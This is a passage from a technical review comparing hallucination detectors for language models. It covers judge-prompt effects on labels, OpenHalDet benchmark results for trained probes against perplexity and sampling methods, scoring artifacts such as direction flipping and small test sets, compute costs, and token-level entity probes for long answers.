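A judge's labels depend on its instructions, and not every prompt allows extra detail. The prompt for GPT-4o mini in *The Illusion of Progress* does, through an example in which a full sentence about Robert Downey Jr. counts as correct when the reference answer is just his name.

In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) tested what happens without such tolerance. They collected human labels for 900 answers and compared seven judges under different prompts. One prompt treated anything the reference didn't support as an error. Another asked only whether the answer contradicted the reference or contained a false claim. With the first prompt, GPT-5.4's kappa with the human labels was between 0.02 and 0.31, depending on which model had written the answers. With the second, it was between 0.62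 and 0.78. Claude Opus 4.7's kappa was about 0.7 with both prompts. A stronger judge therefore doesn't necessarily produce better labels, because it may follow a badly chosen criterion more strictly.

The ROUGE-L cut-offs that agreed best with human judgments in the same study were between 0.03 and 0.07, far below the usual 0.3. Even with these cut-offs, kappa was only 0.40 to 0.48.

*A Tale of Two Error Categories* (Ilia and Aziz, 2026) surveyed 67 papers on uncertainty in generated text and found that 28% used word overlap to decide which answers were correct. Only 14 of the 61 papers that used automatic labels had compared them with human ones.

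Ilia and Aziz also found that labelling mistakes lower the scores of the best detectors the most. On 100 TriviaQA answers from Llama-3.1-8B, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.92 with human labels. Its AUROC was on average 0.11 lower with automatic labels that agreed fairly well with human ones (an F1 above 0.7). Detectors that were weak under human labels scored about the same with automatic labels, and sometimes higher. The judge-scored AUROCs in the re-scoring study could therefore be too low for its strongest detectors, and semantic entropy's real lead might be larger than the table shows. Ielanskyi and colleagues recommend computing the AUROC under several judges and prompts and averaging the results. Using four judges roughly halved the random variation they saw with one.

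### What the re-scoring leaves untested

The study covers only detectors that don't learn from labels, so it gives no direct evidence about linear probes or the separator vector. However, the separator vector lost nine points in one of Park and colleagues' own comparisons when GPT-4o replaced BLEURT as the judge. Because probes also learn from labels, better labels could raise or lower their scores.

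Both models are small, at 7 and 8 billion parameters, and most results come from a single run. The human check covers one model on one dataset, so it is unknown how well GPT-4o mini judged Llama's answers, or either model's answers to SQuAD questions.

SQuAD is the weakest part of the design. Its questions were written about specific passages, but the printed prompts contain only the question. Llama declined to answer 924 of the 4,150 questions when it was given example answers to follow. The study counts every refusal as an error, and refusals make up more than a quarter of Llama's errors in that test. A model that refuses in nearly the same words each time will get a low semantic entropy and a low EigenScore, so both detectors are penalized for treating a sensible refusal as safe.

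## Hidden-state and output-based detectors under one protocol

The re-scoring study leaves open whether a trained probe beats perplexity or repeated sampling on the same answers. The closest to a direct test is *OpenHalDet*, the June 2026 benchmark in which Li and colleagues ran 16 detectors on 17 datasets and four models, using the same stored answers and labels for every detector.

Eight of the datasets test question answering. In two of these, TriviaQA and TruthfulQA, the model answers from memory in its own words. Two others are multiple choice, and four supply a passage. The remaining nine datasets cover retrieved documents, news summaries, mathematics, science, code, tool use and reading in many languages. Because a "hallucination" in these nine can be a wrong sum or a wrong tool call, much of the benchmark does not measure factual errors in the narrow sense.

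### Question answering on two models

The table gives average AUROCs over the eight question-answering datasets, on the 0–100 scale.

| Detector | Use of correctness labels | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Training | 82.0 | 73.7 |
| SAPLMA | Training | 81.0 | 80.9 |
| "Semantic entropy probe" | Training | 81.0 | 64.8 |
| MIND | Training | 77.5 | 75.4 |
| Perplexity | None | 76.0 | 66.6 |
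| SelfCheckGPT (inference model) | None | 73.7 | 62.6 |
| Self-evaluation | None | 71.6 | 76.9 |
| Semantic entropy | None | 62.5 | 59.0 |
| EigenScore | None | 62.0 | 59.4 |
| ICR Probe | Training | 60.7 | 60.6 |
| HaloScope | Tuning | 60.6 | 59.2 |
| Contrast-consistent search | Choice of direction | 55.5 | 58.2 |

PRISM is a small neural network that reads hidden states computed under a special prompt. It ranks first on Llama, where the top four detectors were all trained on correctness labels. Perplexity, which needs no labels or extra text, scores only 1.5 points below the fourth.

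SAPLMA scores the same on Qwen3-8B as on Llama, while PRISM drops eight points and perplexity nine. Self-evaluation becomes the best output-based detector on Qwen, four points behind SAPLMA and ten ahead of perplexity, which looked like the better choice on Llama.

The third row uses quotation marks because its probe was not trained the way the name suggests. Kossen and colleagues' probes learn to predict how much a model's sampled answers disagree, and the benchmark's overview describes this entry the same way. According to the appendix, however, Li and colleagues fitted it with logistic regression on the correctness labels, using hidden states from two token positions. It is therefore an ordinary linear probe, and its score of 81.0 is not evidence that semantic entropy is a good training target.

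### Labels from the same dataset

*OpenHalDet* trains each supervised probe on 60% of a dataset and tests it on another 20% of the same dataset. For Llama-3.2-3B on TriviaQA, the test set has 1,964 answers, so a probe trains on roughly 5,900 labelled answers, while perplexity uses none. The comparison is fair for someone who has thousands of labelled answers to the same kind of question, but most people who deploy a model don't. Srey and colleagues found that probes on raw hidden states lose most of their advantage when the task changes, and the main results of *OpenHalDet* don't cover that case.

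Li and colleagues also use labels for methods whose names don't suggest it. MIND originally made its own pseudo-labels, but they train it on the benchmark's labels because its way of making pseudo-labels was tied to its source data. They use labels to choose HaloScope's number of directions, the sign of its score and its threshold, and to decide which side counts as false in contrast-consistent search. EigenScore is the only one of the eight hidden-state detectors fitted without labels, and it scores about the same as semantic entropy.

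This affects one of the benchmark's main findings, that more access to a model does not guarantee better detection. On Llama-3.2-3B, averaged over all 17 datasets, detectors that use token probabilities score 66.5, those that use only text 66.1, and those that use hidden states 65.9. But the hidden-state average combines MIND, SAPLMA and PRISM, which average 74.0, with five others that average 61.1, so it mostly reflects which weak methods were included.

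Comparing the best trained probe with the best output-based detector is more useful, although choosing the winners after seeing the results flatters both sides.

| Model | Best probe, all 17 datasets | Best output-based, all 17 | Best probe, TriviaQA | Best output-based, TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 75.5 | 69.3 | 86.0 | 84.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.4 | 73.2 | 91.7 | 92.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.7 | 71.8 | 89.5 | 83.6 |
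| Qwen3-14B | 75.7 | 70.6 | 88.6 | 86.1 |

Across all the datasets, the probes lead by four to six points. Their lead is much less consistent on TriviaQA, the larger of the two datasets that test memory. There, SelfCheckGPT ties with SAPLMA on Llama-3.1-8B without using any labels, and the gap is under three points on two other models. The probe clearly wins only on Qwen3-8B.

Li and colleagues also ran seven of the datasets on Llama-3.3-70B. MIND averages 79.6 on them, and self-evaluation, the best output-based detector, averages 74.0. On TriviaQA, the gap between SAPLMA and self-evaluation is 1.3 points. At least up to this size, probes therefore don't become worse than output-based detectors as models grow, but their lead doesn't widen.

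### Scenarios where the order changes

Trained probes do best on tool use, where the model has to write the right call to the right tool. SAPLMA reaches 93.2 on this task with Llama-3.1-8B, ten points above perplexity. But on multilingual reading with Llama-3.2-3B, three detectors based on token probabilities score between 78.9 and 80.3, while the best probe scores 75.1. On code with the same model, self-evaluation and EigenScore both reach 77.4, and SAPLMA reaches 73.2. No detector reaches 70 on news summaries with any of the four models.

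Some of these reversals depend on very few answers. In mathematics on Qwen3-14B, length-normalised entropy, lexical similarity and EigenScore all score about 82, ahead of MIND at 79.4. These scores are averages of two datasets, and the three detectors lead because they score 96 to 99 on SVAMP, a set of short word problems. MIND is ahead of all three on the other dataset, GSM8K.

AUROC is the fraction of pairs of one false and one true answer that a detector ranks correctly, so with few pairs it can take only certain values. Nearly all the printed SVAMP scores for Qwen3-14B are whole multiples of 1/675. The test set has 140 answers, and 5 false and 135 true answers would make 675 pairs. Qwen3-14B therefore evidently got five problems wrong, and the reversal depends on how the detectors ranked those five answers.

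The HotpotQA test set for Qwen3-8B seems to be very small. Its scores are all multiples of 1/64, or halfway between two multiples, which suggests 64 pairs of one wrong and one correct answer, perhaps from four errors and 16 correct answers. The same dataset has 996 test answers for Llama-3.2-3B. HotpotQA still counts for an eighth of Qwen3-8B's question-answering average, and self-evaluation scored 96.9 on it while MIND scored 57.8. Without HotpotQA, self-evaluation's average drops from 76.9 to 74.0 and MIND's rises from 75.4 to 77.9, which puts MIND ahead.

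### Which way the scores point

Several detectors in Park and colleagues' tables do worse than chance. None of the more than 1,000 scores in *OpenHalDet* is below chance (50), which would be extremely unlikely for weak detectors on small test sets.

Li and colleagues' notes on statistics say that they fix each score's direction on the full test set, by the same rule as in the main evaluation, before they resample the answers to compute confidence intervals. They don't state the rule, but the results fit the simplest one, which is to report the larger of the AUROC a and 100 − a. If they used that rule, a detector that ranks answers backwards is scored as if its ranking were reversed, even though a user without labels couldn't know to reverse it.

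The rule inflates weak scores most where the test set is small. HumanEval, a set of programming problems, has 33 test answers. Perplexity's confidence interval there runs from 29.6 to 77.4, which implies a standard error of about 12 points. A detector that is no better than guessing would land about 0.8 × 12, or 10 points, from 50 on average. Because the rule flips scores below 50 to the upper side, that detector's average score would be 60. On TriviaQA the same calculation gives 50.7. Strong detectors gain nothing from the rule, and supervised probes don't need it because they learn their direction in training. The benchmark's weak scores, such as contrast-consistent search's scores in the 50s, are best read as no better than chance and possibly pointing in the wrong direction.

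### How Li and colleagues ran the weak detectors

Li and colleagues run EigenScore with different settings from those Chen and colleagues recommended. They average the hidden states over an answer's tokens, take them from the last layer, and draw five samples at a temperature of 1.0. Chen and colleagues found that a middle layer works better than the last, that the last token works better than the average, and that performance keeps improving up to about 15 samples. Each of these differences should lower EigenScore's performance.

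It is hard to say how much the benchmark's settings lower EigenScore's results. With Llama-3.1-8B, EigenScore scores 73.0 on TriviaQA and 73.4 on SQuAD in the benchmark. *The Illusion of Progress* used ten samples and a language-model judge, and found a mean of 68.6 to 74.6 for the same model, depending on the prompt. The two studies use different questions and prompts, but their results don't suggest that better settings would raise EigenScore above the trained probes.

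Semantic entropy may have a more serious problem. The detector exponentiates and normalises the log-likelihoods of the five samples to get their weights. If the stored values are totals for whole answers, one sample can take nearly all the weight when answers are long. With log-likelihoods of −40, −45, −50, −55 and −60, the first sample gets 99.3% of the weight, so the entropy cannot exceed about 0.04, even if all five answers disagree. With equal weights it would be 1.61. On mathematics problems, where worked solutions are long, semantic entropy scores 50.9 for Llama-3.1-8B, while the other sampling detectors score between 72 and 81.

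On Qwen3-8B, length-normalised entropy and perplexity have the same scores to two decimals on 13 of the 17 datasets. When the samples' likelihoods are missing, the code computes length-normalised entropy from the main answer's token probabilities instead, which ranks answers exactly as perplexity does.

HaloScope's AUROC scores for Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B match to two decimals on nine datasets, including TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and SQuAD. Two models that generate different answers and have hidden states of different sizes should not produce the same score nine times. Some of the scores were probably copied from one model's results to the other's, so HaloScope's 60.6 on question answering deserves little weight until someone re-runs it.

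The benchmark doesn't include the separator vector, although two of the vector's developers helped build the benchmark. The vector's score of 84.2 on TruthfulQA isn't directly comparable to the benchmark's scores, as the next comparison shows.

### One method, several scores

Park et al. and Li et al. tested many of the same detectors on TriviaQA answers from Llama-3.1-8B. Each test set has at least about 2,000 answers, so chance explains little of the differences.

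| Detector | Park and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Self-evaluation | 50.9 | 87.8 |
| Stated confidence | 51.1 | 82.6 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 55.8 | 73.9 |
| Contrast-consistent search | 60.1 | 59.0 |
| Semantic entropy | 68.7 | 70.9 |
| EigenScore | 69.1 | 73.0 |
| HaloScope | 76.2 | 56.3 |
| Perplexity | 76.3 | 91.0 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 80.2 | 87.4 or 92.0 |
| SAPLMA | 83.7 | 91.7 |

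Asking the model about its own answer is useless for detecting errors in one column but works well in the other. SAPLMA beats perplexity by seven points in the first column and by less than one in the second. A reader would conclude from the first paper that a probe is worth training, but might not from the second.

Several design differences could explain the discrepancy. Li and colleagues used the instruction-tuned model, while Park and colleagues name theirs only as LLaMA-3.1-8b. If that was the base version, it would explain much of the discrepancy, because a model without instruction training may be poor at grading an answer on request. The self-evaluation prompts also differ. One study offers the model "(A) True" and "(B) False" and measures the probability of "A", while the other tells the model to grade like a strict teacher and end with "Correct" or "Incorrect".

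The labels also differ. Park and colleagues use BLEURT, and the choice matters more for some detectors than for others. When they had GPT-4o label the SciQ answers instead, contrast-consistent search fell from 77.1 to 52.7, HaloScope from 76.1 to 66.9 and perplexity from 52.6 to 41.3. The perplexity result also shows that they did not flip the direction of the scores, because the larger-of-two rule would have turned 41.3 into 58.7, an apparent improvement on the BLEURT result.

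The same point helps explain the most obvious conflict over EigenScore. On TruthfulQA with Llama-3.1-8B, Park and colleagues report a score of 45.3, which is worse than chance, and Li and colleagues report 53.3. Reversing the sign of the detector would turn 45.3 into 54.7, so the two results may be nearly the same finding with opposite signs. Both test sets have only 150 to 200 answers, so neither score can be distinguished from chance, which is 50.

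Aiersilan found 43.3 with the instruction-tuned version, but the answers in that test came from the dataset, and a sampling detector can't judge supplied answers. Park and colleagues list 51.9 on Llama-2-7B-chat, a figure they copied from the HaloScope paper. Four tests of this detector on this dataset, with different designs, all gave results near chance, as expected if models tend to repeat popular misconceptions in every sample.

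So scores can't be compared across papers, even for the same detector, model and dataset. Both papers include SAPLMA, but it isn't a reliable yardstick. Its scores are close on TruthfulQA (78.2 and 76.9) but differ by eight points on TriviaQA, and there is no reason to think the separator vector's score would change by the same amount.

### What detection costs

Li and colleagues also timed the detectors on up to 100 examples from each of four datasets, using Llama-3.2-3B and a single GPU. The totals include the time spent on any extra text a detector needs.

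| Detector | Seconds per 100 examples | Extra tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 4.5 | 0 |
| SAPLMA | 4.6 | 0 |
| Stated confidence | 10.9 | 3 |
| Self-evaluation | 173.9 | 68 |
| EigenScore | 433.7 | 224 |
| Semantic entropy | 443.8 | 224 |

EigenScore takes 94 times as long as SAPLMA, almost entirely because of the sampling. Length-normalised entropy needs only 0.03 milliseconds per answer for its own arithmetic and still costs 435 seconds. Comparing sampling detectors by how fast they score the samples is therefore beside the point. (One of them, SAR, has a listed time of 5.1 seconds although it needs the same five samples, so its figure probably leaves the sampling out.)

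Probes take less compute than sampling and, to a lesser extent, self-evaluation, but no less than detectors that reuse the probabilities of the answer itself, such as perplexity. The times also leave out labeling the training data, which requires finding reference answers to the questions and paying a judge to compare them with the model's answers.

The timing runs also show the effect of having few labels. With 100 examples per dataset and the usual split, a probe has about 60 labelled answers to learn from. SAPLMA averages 58.3 in these runs, compared with 72.5 on the same four datasets in the main results, while perplexity rises from 67.3 to 77.3. Both shifts are partly noise, because each dataset has only about 20 test answers. But 60 labels is a realistic number for a team starting on a new kind of question, and in these runs perplexity scores higher than SAPLMA, the reverse of their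 order in the main table.

### Long answers

Sampling takes more computation as answers get longer. A second 500-token answer means generating another 500 tokens, and the detector then has to match claims across the two texts. In *Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation*, Han and colleagues (2025) tested probes that read a single long answer, on open models with up to 405 billion parameters. The probes did about as well as sampling methods while using up to 100 times less computation. Generating even a few extra answers takes substantial computation with models that large, so a probe is useful even if it only matches the sampling methods.

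A single score for a 500-token answer is of limited use because most of the answer may be right. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* instead scores every token as the model writes it, looking for invented names, dates, citations and other entities. An entity has a fixed place in the text, but a claim may be spread over a sentence, so a detector has to wait for the sentence to end and often rephrase the claim before checking it.

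To get labels for individual tokens, they started from LongFact, a set of 2,280 questions that call for detailed answers, and added about ten times as many new prompts on specialised topics, famous people, academic references and court cases. Each prompt also asked for as many names, numbers and dates as possible, which encourages invention. Claude 4 Sonnet, with web search, then marked the entities in each answer and labelled them as supported, unsupported or impossible to settle. Entities with either of the last two labels count as invented.

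The labels used to train and test the probe are far from perfect. A person who checked the labels of 50 entities agreed with 84% of them. In a second test, the researchers inserted errors into paraphrased Wikipedia passages. Claude caught 729 of 904 errors (81%) and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unaltered entities. If the same rates held for ordinary answers in which one entity in five was invented, then out of 100 entities Claude would flag 16 of the 20 invented ones and 13 of the 80 real ones, so nearly half of the "invented" labels would be wrong.

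The probe itself is linear and reads a layer 95% of the way through the model, which is layer 76 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B. Training it raises a difficulty that short answers don't have. In "born in 2002", only the last digits may be wrong, but all the tokens carry the label "invented". Suppose the probe gives three tokens of an invented entity the probabilities 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9. A loss that treats each token separately is

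−ln 0.1 − ln 0.1 − ln 0.9 = 4.71

and it pushes the probe to raise the first two, which contain no error. A loss based only on the highest score in the span is −ln 0.9 = 0.11, so the probe can leave the harmless tokens alone. For a real entity with the same three scores, the second loss would be −ln(1 − 0.9) = 2.30, because one false alarm is enough to spoil the span.

Training begins with the first loss, which gives every token a steady signal, and shifts gradually to the second. Tokens inside entities get ten times the weight of other tokens, because most of the text contains no entity and the probe could otherwise do well by giving every token a low score.

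On long answers from Llama-3.3-70B, the linear probe has an AUROC of 87, compared with 71 for a version of semantic entropy adapted to long text. That 16-point gap is much wider than most of the gaps in *OpenHalDet*. A probe trained together with LoRA adapters, the small trainable matrices that Park and colleagues also tried, reaches 90.

Part of that gap again arises because the probe was trained on a large set of labelled answers, while semantic entropy used none. The test also takes the entities as given. Each entity gets the highest score among its tokens, and the AUROC compares invented entities with real ones, so a false alarm on an ordinary word between two entities does not affect the result. A reader who saw the flags on screen would notice those false alarms too.

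The kind of training text affected how well probes generalized. Probes trained on long answers also worked on short trivia answers, but probes trained on short answers did not reach the same level on long ones. This agrees with what Srey and colleagues found when they applied benchmark-trained probes to long texts. Probes trained on entities also detected wrong answers to mathematics problems, which is harder to explain, since an incorrect result is not an invented name.

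LoRA adapters change the model's computation in all the layers before the probe, so they can change what the model writes while the detector is on. The researchers add a training penalty to limit this, which keeps the text closer to the original model's but loses some detection performance. A plain linear probe avoids this tradeoff because it doesn't change the text, and its scores come from the same pass that writes the text. As a proof of concept, the researchers used the running scores to make a model decline to answer once the risk of an invented detail became too high. A detector that must first collect several complete answers cannot do this.
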